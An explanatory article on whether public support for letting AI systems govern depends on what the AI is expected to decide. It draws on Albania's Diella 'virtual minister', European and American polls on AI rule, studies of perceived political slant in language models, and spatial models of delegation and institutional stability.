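# Support for AI authority that depends on what the AI is expected to decide

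## What does it mean for support for AI authority to depend on its decisions?

AI authority is power given to an AI system to make decisions that bind people, rather than to advise humans who decide. Suppose a government proposes to let an AI system set income tax rates, and two voters, Vera and Tomas, both back the plan. Vera backs it because she expects the system to cut taxes. Tomas has no idea what rates it will choose, but he backs it because it would apply published rules to everyone alike, with no favours for people who know a minister. A pollster who asks whether an AI should set tax rates will record the same answer from both.

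Now suppose both learn that the system will raise taxes, under the same published rules. Vera turns against it and Tomas does not. If instead the procedure changed, so that the system still cut taxes but used secret rules with exemptions for a favoured few, Vera might well keep supporting it, while Tomas would stop.

Vera's support is *content-dependent*, meaning that it would change if the decision-maker's expected decisions changed while its procedures stayed the same. The test is what a person would do in that hypothetical case, whatever reason they give for their support. Vera may sincerely tell the pollster that she admires the machine's neutrality and still stop supporting the machine when the rates go up. Content-dependence comes in degrees; Tomas might accept a rise of two percentage points but not a top rate of 95 per cent.

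Holding the procedure fixed is hard. When Tomas hears of the tax rise, he may suspect that somebody has tampered with the rules. His support then falls for a procedural reason, though to an observer he looks just like Vera. Another voter may like published rules only because they tend to produce sensible rates over time. If that voter would abandon the AI on learning that its rules produce bad rates, their support depends indirectly on content.

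Researchers cannot observe the same voter in both situations at once, so they compare randomly assigned groups. In a vignette experiment, respondents read randomly varied versions of a short scenario. For example, half might read that the tax AI will cut rates and half that it will raise them. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge options with several features that all vary at random, such as the expected tax policy, whether the rules are public, and whether a minister can overrule the system. Researchers then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. Both designs give an average change across many people, which may hide the fact that a few people's support changes a lot while most people's does not change at all.

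Vera and Tomas give their support before the AI has decided anything, which is different from accepting a decision it has already made. Acceptance is most informative when it comes from people who wanted a different decision. Political scientists call acceptance by these people *losers' consent*.

### Favourable decisions and good decisions

Vera's reasons for wanting lower tax rates may be unselfish. For example, she may earn too little to pay income tax but think lower rates will bring jobs to her town. Whether or not her reasons are selfish, she cares about *outcome favourability*, which is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted.

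A third voter, Irena, wants the income tax rates that do the least damage to employment while raising the sum that parliament has fixed. She thinks an AI will calculate them better than the finance ministry does. She would accept higher rates if the AI found they were needed, but she would withdraw her support if its revenue forecasts kept missing by a tenth. Irena cares about *outcome quality*, which is how well a decision achieves its aim (for example, how accurate it is), regardless of who benefits. Her support is also content-dependent, because worse decisions would end it, but it doesn't depend on the decisions favouring her own side. A researcher who reports only that people support an AI for its "good outcomes" fails to distinguish Irena's reason from Vera's.

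Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, distinguish two parts of how citizens judge political results. Citizens consider whether decisions can achieve goals set in advance, such as economic growth or environmental sustainability, and how favourable they find those decisions.

The distinction between wanting good decisions and wanting decisions one agrees with is clearest where people agree on the aim. A benefits office either paid an eligible claimant the right amount or it did not. Much of the disagreement over tax rates, however, is about the aim itself. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, takes up the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that AI optimises goals somebody has already defined, whereas democratic politics includes working out what the goals should be. If that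 is right, Irena's "accurate" tax rate is accurate only relative to a goal that somebody chose, and her position stays distinct from Vera's only as long as parliament chooses that goal. Once the AI chooses the goal too, it is hard to tell whether someone wants good decisions or decisions they agree with.

### Kinds of legitimacy

An authority has *procedural legitimacy* if its legitimacy comes from how decisions are made and by whom. It has *outcome legitimacy*, also called output legitimacy, if its legitimacy comes from what is decided and what results. Research on the European Union has produced a finer division, which Starke and Lünich trace to the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt:

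- *Input legitimacy* is responsiveness to citizens' concerns through their participation, above all in free elections and public debate.
- *Throughput legitimacy* concerns what happens between the vote and the policy: whether decision-makers are accountable, transparent and open to consultation.
- *Output legitimacy* is how effectively the resulting policies serve the people.

Input and throughput are both procedural, but a person can care about one without the other. Tomas's published rules are a throughput virtue whether or not anyone voted for them.

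König argues that using AI to guide or replace political decisions puts output legitimacy ahead of input legitimacy, because results become the excuse for giving citizens' preferences less weight. It also disturbs throughput legitimacy, because people who believe that a system can compute the best solution no longer have a reason to contest it. Starke and Lünich, who measured input, throughput and output legitimacy in an experiment on the EU budget, add that citizens may also doubt an AI's output legitimacy, since they may not believe that it decides better than humans do.

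*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide, which surveys can measure. *Normative legitimacy* is an authority's actual moral entitlement to decide, which doesn't depend on what people believe, so surveys can't establish it. An authority can have either one without the other. Starke and Lünich warn that citizens may reject a system as illegitimate even if it produces high-quality results and works transparently and fairly. A large majority may also believe in the authority of a ruler who has no right to rule. If most voters were like Vera, the tax AI would be popular, but that wouldn't settle whether it was entitled to tax the minority who voted against it.

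Two older distinctions are similar to this one. Political scientists distinguish specific support, which is approval of an institution's current decisions, from diffuse support, which is an attachment that outlasts decisions one dislikes. Philosophers describe authority as content-independent, meaning that a directive gives people a reason to comply because of who issued it, not because of what it requires.

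### From advice to rule

The more power an AI would get, the more a person agrees to by supporting its authority. *Algorithmic decision-making* is the broad term for decisions that a computer system makes wholly or partly, whether or not anyone calls it AI. The term covers very different arrangements.

| Role of the AI | In the tax example | Who makes the binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advising officials | The AI forecasts what several possible rates would raise | Ministers and parliament |
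| Deciding individual cases | Parliament sets the rates; the AI assesses each person's bill | The AI, within rules that humans made |
| Deciding policy with a human veto | The AI sets the rates; parliament can block them | The AI, unless humans step in |
| Replacing elected politicians | The AI sets the rates and decides what taxation is for | The AI |

The range of AI authority starts with advice, which binds nobody. Governments have used such advice for years. König notes that finance ministries use algorithmic simulations to plan policy, and public administrations use AI to forecast health care needs and flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. Such systems can already do serious harm to individuals. Starke and Lünich cite a report by the research institute AI Now on systems that falsely accused citizens of fraud or mistakenly reduced their disability benefits, and on the wave of lawsuits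 that followed in the United States.

Some arrangements fall between two rows. In the hybrid version that Starke and Lünich put to their respondents, politicians make the final decision, but they choose from options that an AI has suggested. Formal roles can also mislead, because an official who signs every AI recommendation without reading it has handed the decision to the AI, even if the rules assign it to the official.

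The level should affect what kind of support is possible. A system that only applies fixed tax rates to individual incomes gives Vera little to hope for, because parliament has already settled the question she cares about. Support at that level has to rest mostly on accuracy or fair procedure. At higher levels, an AI makes more contested choices, so people have more reason to ask which side its decisions will favor.

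### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

The best-known claim to the top of the range comes from Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella ("sun") would be a minister in the new government, responsible for public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private firms. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that answered questions on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". All three imaginary voters could have welcomed this. A builder who had always lost to better-connected rivals might expect to win at last, a stickler for rules might want every bid judged alike, and a taxpayer might want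 cheaper roads.

Diella received much less legal authority than the announcement suggested. President Bajram Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the plan violated the constitution, CP24 (2025) reported. His decree of 15 September appointing the cabinet did not include Diella among the ministers, and it made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The cabinet list on the Albanian Government's website likewise mentions Diella only in the prime minister's entry, as one of Rama's responsibilities.

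At the launch of a platform for start-up grants, Rama said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" and described the system's job as processing data quickly, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role and quoted an information technology specialist, Besmir Semanaj, who called it "just a chatbot". Rama has said that it will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. Diella's title therefore fits the bottom row of the table, although its current job fits the top row. Since Diella has made no known decisions for anyone to accept or resist, Albanians who approve of it are approving of what they expect it to do.

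Objections came at once and were mostly about procedure. DW explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj argued that a minister is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm cannot be. Semanaj complained that nobody outside the government knew what data the system relied on or who maintained it. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought the whole thing was a distraction that had the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that when Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament on 18 September, the avatar said by video that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them". Opposition lawmakers, who also disputed the result of that year's election, walked out.

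In December 2025, anti-corruption investigators took action against eight people, including the head of the National Agency for the Information Society, the state body that built Diella, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the investigation was still under way when Diella completed its first year. The affair shows how hard it is in practice to change the decisions people expect without also changing the procedures. Albanians who became less supportive of Diella after the arrests may have begun to expect that the wrong firms would win tenders, or they may have objected to the people behind Diella, regardless of which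 firms won.

Rama has since argued against machine authority, telling the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy", in the Albanian text given by Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Rama added that every decision with public impact must still be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. This claim about normative legitimacy rests on procedure, so corruption-free tenders would not be enough to make a machine's authority legitimate.

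The Constitutional Court took a similar line two weeks later, on 8 October 2026, when it rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the provisions on Diella. The judges held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, as summarised in Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In its full reasons, which followed on 9 November, the court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data and neither an office-holder nor a ministry, so the constitutional rules on who may hold office do not apply to it, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. The majority upheld the decrees largely because they created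 no new powers or structures. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* still calls Diella a "virtual minister" in its report of a video message in which Diella presented a reform to centralise public procurement.

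## How many people would let an AI govern, and what do they expect it to decide?

Depending on the question, between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and about two in five young American voters, have said they would let an AI make decisions that politicians now make. Support is much lower when the question makes clear that the AI would decide alone. None of the polls specified which policies the AI would adopt, so Vera, who expects tax cuts, and Tomas, who likes published rules, would again give the same answer.

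### The main polls

The earliest of these polls is *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. The centre surveyed 2,576 adults online in January 2019 and asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Overall, 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands, with Germany and the United Kingdom both at 31 per cent. The overall figure looks low, because seven of the eight countries were at 25 per cent or more and the simple average of all eight is 29. The target was 300 respondents per country, so each national figure could be off by nearly six points in either direction.

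In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries a different question, which NBC Washington paraphrases as how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving the freed seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, as were 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) adds that majorities opposed the idea in the UK (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56 per cent) and Germany (54 per cent).

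European support may not have doubled between 2019 and 2021, because the question changed and so did the list of countries, which included Poland and Estonia in 2021. British support was 31 per cent both times, according to IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. Dutch support was 43 per cent in 2019 and at most 44 per cent in 2021. The 2021 question also combined two proposals, so people who mainly wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes regardless of what they thought of AI.

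In the United States, the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked about a much larger transfer of power in a survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. It told respondents that AI had advanced and that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give "an advanced AI system the authority to control the majority of public policy ..." (full wording in Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025). Forty-one per cent were in favour, 49 per cent were against and 10 per cent were unsure. Strong opponents (34 per cent) outnumbered strong supporters (20 per cent).

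Two further questions went beyond ordinary policy. About 36 per cent would revise the Constitution to let an AI determine people's rights, including those to speech, religious practice and property. And 35 per cent would put an AI in command of the world's largest armed forces, described in the question as a way to reduce deaths in war. Fifty-six per cent opposed each proposal.

The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank with its own Socialism Research Center, sponsored the poll, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The sponsor's politics are a reason to check the wording closely, though they don't make the answers false. All three questions began with a complaint or a problem that the AI might be expected to fix, and none mentioned a drawback.

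British and Japanese respondents were cooler. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, report online surveys from November 2024, with 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in the final analysis. Respondents rated two possible uses of AI in politics over the next few years, on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"):

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
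|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible rating to AI or robots making the decisions, and almost half gave that rating to AI that only helps. The word "robots" may have put some people off, but it can't explain the low ratings for AI assistance, because the word wasn't used there.

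American polls from 2026 also show little support for AI rule. In October, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that about 8 in 10 US adults think it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The question was about AI in general, so a voter who wanted an AI to set tax rates subject to a veto by Congress could still agree that human control is important. That view is harder to reconcile with letting an AI make most policy decisions. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) states the main finding of an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026.

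Young people's answers are the hardest to reconcile. Fortune reports that Americans under 30 are more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60. Yet in Rasmussen's sample, about half of voters under 30 would give an AI control of most policy, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 35 to 39. Some people may hold both views because they worry about AI companies but trust legislators even less. Different samples and question wording could also explain some of the contrast.

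### How much support depends on the wording

Comparing different polls is risky because their countries, years and age groups vary as well as their questions. It is more reliable to ask the same people several questions. Pickering and colleagues did this and found that support was lower for AI deciding for politicians than for AI helping them, by 0.72 points on a five-point scale in the UK and 0.27 in Japan. British university graduates were more favourable than other people to AI helping MPs but less favourable to AI replacing them, which suggests that they saw these as two separate proposals rather than different degrees of the same one.

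IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) provides the best evidence on whether people want a human to make the final decision. The survey covered more than 3,000 people in 10 European countries, according to Davies (2024). Respondents said whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of government decision, choosing between full automation, AI with some human supervision, and no AI.

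| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

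For every task, at least two thirds of the people who accepted AI wanted a human to supervise it. For welfare claims, 59 per cent of Europeans would let AI decide, but only 12 per cent would let it do so without supervision, and a pollster could truthfully report either figure as the level of support. The answer option did not define supervision, which could mean anything from reconsidering each case to skimming a monthly summary.

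Opposition also rose with how seriously the decision could affect a person. In the UK, 79.5 per cent opposed AI in parole decisions, which a prisoner can't ignore the way an unemployed applicant can ignore a bad job suggestion. All six tasks involve applying rules that humans have made, which is far less power than the AI would have had in Rasmussen's question. The Europeans who refused to let an AI assess visas would probably also refuse to let it write immigration law, though the survey did not ask them.

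Support also depends on whether the question mentions a human alternative. In 2021, IE University found that only a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a human civil servant for decisions on their welfare payments or work visas. The 2024 figures for the same kinds of decision are higher, perhaps because people can be comfortable with an AI without preferring it to a person.

It is less certain whether people are more willing to replace some politicians than most of them. The 2021 question, about some seats, drew 51 per cent support in Europe, and Rasmussen's, about most lawmakers' power, drew 41 per cent among young Americans. But age alone could upset this comparison, since a summary of the 2021 report in The Living Library puts support above 60 per cent among Europeans aged 25 to 34. The same summary says only that the algorithm would take the seats of the parliamentarians who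 had been cut, whereas the title of IE University's press release said Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots". An algorithm with a tenth of the seats could lose every vote, but many readers of the press release must have pictured machines holding most or all of the seats.

### The unspecified AI

Pollsters have hardly ever told respondents what the AI would decide, who would build it or which goals it would pursue, and better wording about roles would not solve this deeper problem. Each respondent has to imagine an AI. One may picture an incorruptible accountant, while another pictures a chatbot that shares their opinions. The resulting percentage combines answers about different systems, so it doesn't measure support for any particular one.

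In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, revisits the 2021 poll and describes several forms that AI in politics could take. A chatbot could hold office like a human politician. Each citizen could program an AI agent with their own preferences, and the agents would negotiate laws among themselves, as the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed. The most radical option is an *algocracy*, a regime run by algorithms without human input. Under Hidalgo's proposal, Vera could expect her agent to press for tax cuts because she would have told it to, but she would have no such assurance about an algocracy. A respondent asked only about "an AI" may have any of these forms in mind.

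Journalists also assume details that survey questions leave out. The Washington Times (2025) described young voters polled by Rasmussen as willing to hand policy to an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently". The question included a complaint about officials' effectiveness but left respondents to infer that an AI would do better.

Who supports AI authority gives some indirect clues about what people expect from it. In the US, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) shows support from 55 per cent of conservatives, 45 per cent of moderates and 28 per cent of liberals, which would be surprising if most people expected an AI to govern from the left. Right-leaning Britons were also more supportive than left-leaning ones in Pickering and colleagues' survey, but ideology had no significant effect in Japan, and IE University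 found none in Europe in 2019.

The American gap might mean that young conservatives expect an AI to adopt conservative policies, or that they are more willing to take power away from legislators, whoever receives it. The parties differed much less than the ideological groups, with 46 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats in favour. This is some evidence against the idea that either party's voters see the AI as an ally.

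Both sets of pollsters offered a simpler explanation, that people are fed up with politicians. IE University's researchers suggested in 2019 that support for AI probably reflected growing mistrust of governments, and Heartland's Donald Kendal told The Washington Times that young voters believe the current system is failing them. If so, supporters of AI authority may be rejecting current politicians without firm expectations about what an AI would decide.

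The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In Japan, people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians, and in the UK trust in government made no significant difference. Trust is also an imprecise measure, since some people may be inclined by temperament to trust both politicians and AI. Pickering and colleagues also cite König's finding that Germans with populist views tended to be sceptical of AI in politics. König found more support among people who judge democracy by what it delivers and less among those who value participation. This is perhaps the best evidence that supporters are thinking about results, though it does not show whether they want effective government or policies they agree with.

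Many people who think AI is beneficial apparently do not want it to govern them. In Japan, each extra point of agreement (on a seven-point scale) that AI has many beneficial applications was associated with 0.18 points more support for AI that helps parliamentarians, but only 0.07 points more for AI that decides in politicians' place.

IE University came closest to specifying an AI's political choices in 2024. It asked people to imagine an app that suggested candidates based on their political opinions, and whether they would trust it to vote on their behalf. Only 21 per cent said yes, with 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 agreeing and 9 per cent of those over 65. If the app worked, it would vote much as its owner would, so people who refused had little reason to fear it would back the other side. They may have doubted that it would read their views correctly, or thought that people should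 cast their own votes.

Other pollsters have told respondents that the AI performs well, though not in questions about government. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 3,010 adults in 10 countries chose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, and 90 per cent chose the human. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Some 81 per cent wanted both together and 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. These answers suggest that good results are often not enough to make people prefer an AI to a human. They do not settle the question, because respondents may not believe in a flawless machine even when told to assume one, and because people want more from a boss than an absence of errors.

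### Is the imagined AI politically neutral?

People who want an AI in government often say that it would have no interests of its own. Lechterman notes the appeal of politicians who are not easily tempted by money, power or glory, and Rama similarly promised that Diella's tenders would be incorruptible. But a system that nobody can bribe may still favour one side. Lechterman points out that chatbots pick up biases from their training data and their programmers' assumptions.

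Likely voters are divided over whether AI will be used more to control individuals or to empower them over the next decade. In a separate Heartland poll of 1,067 likely voters in spring 2025, published in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 42 per cent expected control, 33 per cent expected empowerment, and 25 per cent were not sure. Experience with chatbots may not resolve this disagreement. "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge," the researcher Katherine Ognyanova said of the Rutgers survey.

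*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show how far the answers were from some correct midpoint, but the agreement between the parties makes the result hard to attribute to partisan suspicion.

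This makes the American poll more puzzling, because the conservatives who were keenest on AI authority belong to the side that sees the most bias against it in existing chatbots. Perhaps they were imagining a different kind of AI, or thought that even a left-leaning one would be better than Congress. These are guesses, since nobody has asked the same people both sets of questions.

The companies that build the models have also tested their political behaviour, with more favourable results. *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from various political positions. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on neutral questions but showed bias more often on emotionally charged ones, especially those worded from a liberal position. An AI's political behaviour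 can therefore change when the company releases a new version or a user rephrases the question.

Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguments for each party's health policy, and had an AI grader check whether each model handled both equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 per cent, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent. A voter's expectation that "an AI" will be impartial could therefore be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on the model.

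Even a perfect score would not show that a model would govern neutrally. A chatbot can give both sides of a tax debate equally good arguments because it doesn't have to choose between them. An AI with authority over tax would have to pick a rate, and any rate would suit some voters better than others. People can most realistically expect impartiality in tasks such as processing tax returns, where humans have already chosen the policy. Probably no decision-maker could exercise the powers in Rasmussen's question impartially.

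## How can expected decisions determine whom people want in charge?

A voter choosing between an AI and a human government is considering both what each would decide and how it would decide. Political scientists have long studied a similar choice, a legislature's decision whether to delegate a matter to an agency, and a simple version of their models also applies to voters. In this version, an AI could lose nearly all its supporters and gain as many new ones without changing at all.

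### A model of delegation

Every possible tax policy can be placed on a line from 0 (the lowest taxes) to 10 (the highest), with a voter's favourite at point x. The voter doesn't know exactly what a decision-maker will do but expects it to choose m on average, with variance s², which measures how widely its decisions are likely to scatter around m.

The voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from x, the voter's preferred policy, so a policy three points away is nine times as bad as a policy one point away. The average loss over everything the decision-maker might do is (m − x)² + s², where m is the mean of the possible policies and s² is their variance. Suppose a decision-maker is equally likely to choose 4 or 6, so m is 5 and s² is 1. A voter at 7 would lose 9 from the first policy and 1 from the second. The average is 5, which equals (5 − 7)² + 1. Unpredictability adds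 s² to every voter's loss, wherever they are on the line.

Rule by AI adds a fixed procedural penalty, v, which is how much the voter minds an AI being in charge, whatever it decides. The voter backs the AI when its total, (m − x)² + s² + v, is lower than the human government's (m − x)² + s².

Vera, who wants tax cuts, cares mainly about m. Irena, who worries about bad forecasts, cares mainly about s². Tomas likes the AI's published rules, so his v is negative.

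Now suppose voters expect the AI to choose 5, with a variance of 1, and the government to choose 7, with a variance of 4, and that v is 5 for every voter. A voter at 4 would lose 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 under the AI and 9 + 4 = 13 under the government, and so backs the AI. More generally, a voter at x backs the AI when (5 − x)² + 6 < (7 − x)² + 4. This simplifies to 31 − 10x < 53 − 14x, so every voter below 5.5 backs the AI.

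Then an election brings in a government that voters expect to choose 3, again with a variance of 4. The condition becomes 31 − 10x < 13 − 6x, so now only voters above 4.5 back the AI. The voter at 4 would lose 5 under the new government, less than under the AI, and so stops backing the AI.

| Government's expected policy | Who backs the AI | Share, if voters are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Everyone below 5.5 | 55% |
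| 5 | Nobody | 0% |
| 3 | Everyone above 4.5 | 55% |

Support for the AI would be 55 per cent both before and after the election, even though 45 per cent of voters would have stopped supporting it and another 45 per cent would have started. Only voters between 4.5 and 5.5 would support it against both governments. A pollster who saw only the totals might conclude that opinion was stable.

Against a government at 5, the AI has no supporters, because both would adopt the same policy on average and the AI's greater reliability, worth 3, doesn't make up for a v of 5. A party that wanted to prevent AI rule could therefore succeed by moving to the centre, without arguing against machines. An experiment on the US Federal Reserve, discussed later, helps to show whether real voters are this sensitive to the human alternative.

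The voters between 4.5 and 5.5 back the AI because its policy suits them, though they may look committed to it. The direct test of whether support depends on content is to change the policy voters expect. If these voters expected the AI to choose 9 while the government was at 7, they would all stop backing it, and only voters above 8.5 would back it.

Voters with a very large v never switch. Leaving v aside, the most anyone could gain by choosing the AI over either government, at 3 or at 7, is 27, so anyone whose v is above 27 opposes the AI both times. With these variances, a v above 103 would outweigh any combination of policies on the line, even if the AI chose the voter's favourite and the government chose the opposite extreme. Anyone whose v is below −13 backs the AI against both governments. How large v must be to outweigh policy depends on how much the possible policies differ. If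 parliament let the AI choose only between 4.9 and 5.1, the AI's policy would hardly matter, and even a small difference in v could decide a voter's view.

So far, voters have compared the AI with the government of the day, but the AI might outlast that government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs make it hard for governments to take the power back. A voter who expects this should compare the AI with all the governments that might otherwise follow. If each future government is equally likely to be at 3 or 7, human government has an average policy of 5 and a variance of 8, with 4 from each government's unpredictability and 4 from not knowing which one will win. Every voter then prefers the AI by a margin of 2, but would oppose it if v were above 7. The partisan switching disappears because nobody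 knows which side the AI would keep out of power.

### The ally principle

According to the *ally principle* in the study of delegation, people delegate power to the agent whose preferences are closest to their own. In the tax example, with the government at 7, this would put the dividing line at 6, halfway between the government and the AI. The AI's lower variance raises the line to 6.75, and v then lowers it to 5.5. A voter at 5.8 therefore prefers the human government despite being closer to the AI.

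Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, notes that in standard models the principle holds if the possible agents are fully informed and differ only in ideology, but can fail if some are more capable than others or if the agents lack information. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on people disliking risk. Many more depend on assuming, as the tax example does, that uncertainty is the same whatever policy the agent picks. A real tax AI might predict the effects of a small change far better than those of a radical one, in which case s² would rise as m moved away from current policy.

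The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. Jo explains that researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so most test whether legislators delegate less when the other party controls the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the US Congress delegates less in that situation, but Volden found no such pattern in state legislatures' delegation of welfare policy.

Recent work on AI also weighs agreement against competence. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), it can be rational to delegate certain kinds of problem to an AI whose values differ moderately from one's own, if the AI has sufficiently accurate beliefs or can solve problems that people can't. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for guidance because government agencies, like AI systems, may know more than their overseers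 but pursue different goals. Caputo also warns that delegation may undermine the legitimacy of governance. This concern resembles v, one voter's dislike, but a loss of legitimacy would be a problem for the whole society.

Giving a human the power to overrule the AI makes the forecast harder. In Jo's model, a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can change it, but loses something by doing so. Suppose the AI is the subordinate and favours a policy at 5, while the minister is the boss, favours 8, and will intervene only if the policy is more than two points away. An AI that chose strategically would set the policy at 6, the closest point to 5 that the minister would leave alone. If the minister favoured 6.5, the AI could choose 5. Voters would have to predict what the two will do together, which may differ from what either would do alone. Jo shows that a legislature can even do better by delegating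 to people who disagree with it, if their disagreements with each other move policy towards what the legislature wants.

### Are institutions more stable than policies?

If people choose a decision-maker for its policies, their support should be about as unstable as their majorities on policy. This is the *inheritability* argument, and it comes from the political scientist William Riker. Majority rule often has no stable winner. Suppose an AI, a parliament and a board of experts would each adopt a different package of taxes and spending, and voters form three equal blocs:

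- The first bloc likes the AI's package best, then parliament's, then the board's.
- The second bloc likes parliament's best, then the board's, then the AI's.
- The third bloc likes the board's best, then the AI's, then parliament's.

Two thirds of voters prefer the AI's package to parliament's, two thirds prefer parliament's to the board's, and two thirds prefer the board's to the AI's. If voters care only about policy, majorities will vote to replace parliament with the AI, the AI with the board, and the board with parliament, without end. The tax example can't produce such a cycle because its policies lie on a single line, where the middle voter's choice always wins. Cycles become possible when policies differ on two or more issues.

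In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) concluded that stable majorities are rare, if they exist at all, and described institutions as "congealed tastes". People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change the rules. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), Riker called rules or institutions "just more alternatives in the policy space", though he expected their instability to take longer to appear.

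In *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Barberà and Jackson (2004) later made part of this argument precise by asking which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. In their model, a rule is the number of votes a change needs to pass. Each voter has some probability of favouring a change and gains 1 if their side wins and nothing if it loses, so voters judge a rule only by how often they expect to win under it. A rule is *self-stable* if no alternative rule could win enough votes under it to replace it.

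Some societies have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of the five voters have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. The first three want a change to require two votes, the fourth wants it to require three, and the fifth four. If the rule is four votes, the first four voters can lower it to three. The first three can then lower it to two, which gives the fourth and fifth voters enough votes to raise it back to three.

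One remedy is to make the rules harder to change than ordinary policy. Simple majority rule is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, but not always if changing it requires a two-thirds vote. California had the reverse arrangement, in which school bonds needed a two-thirds vote but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent, too little to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

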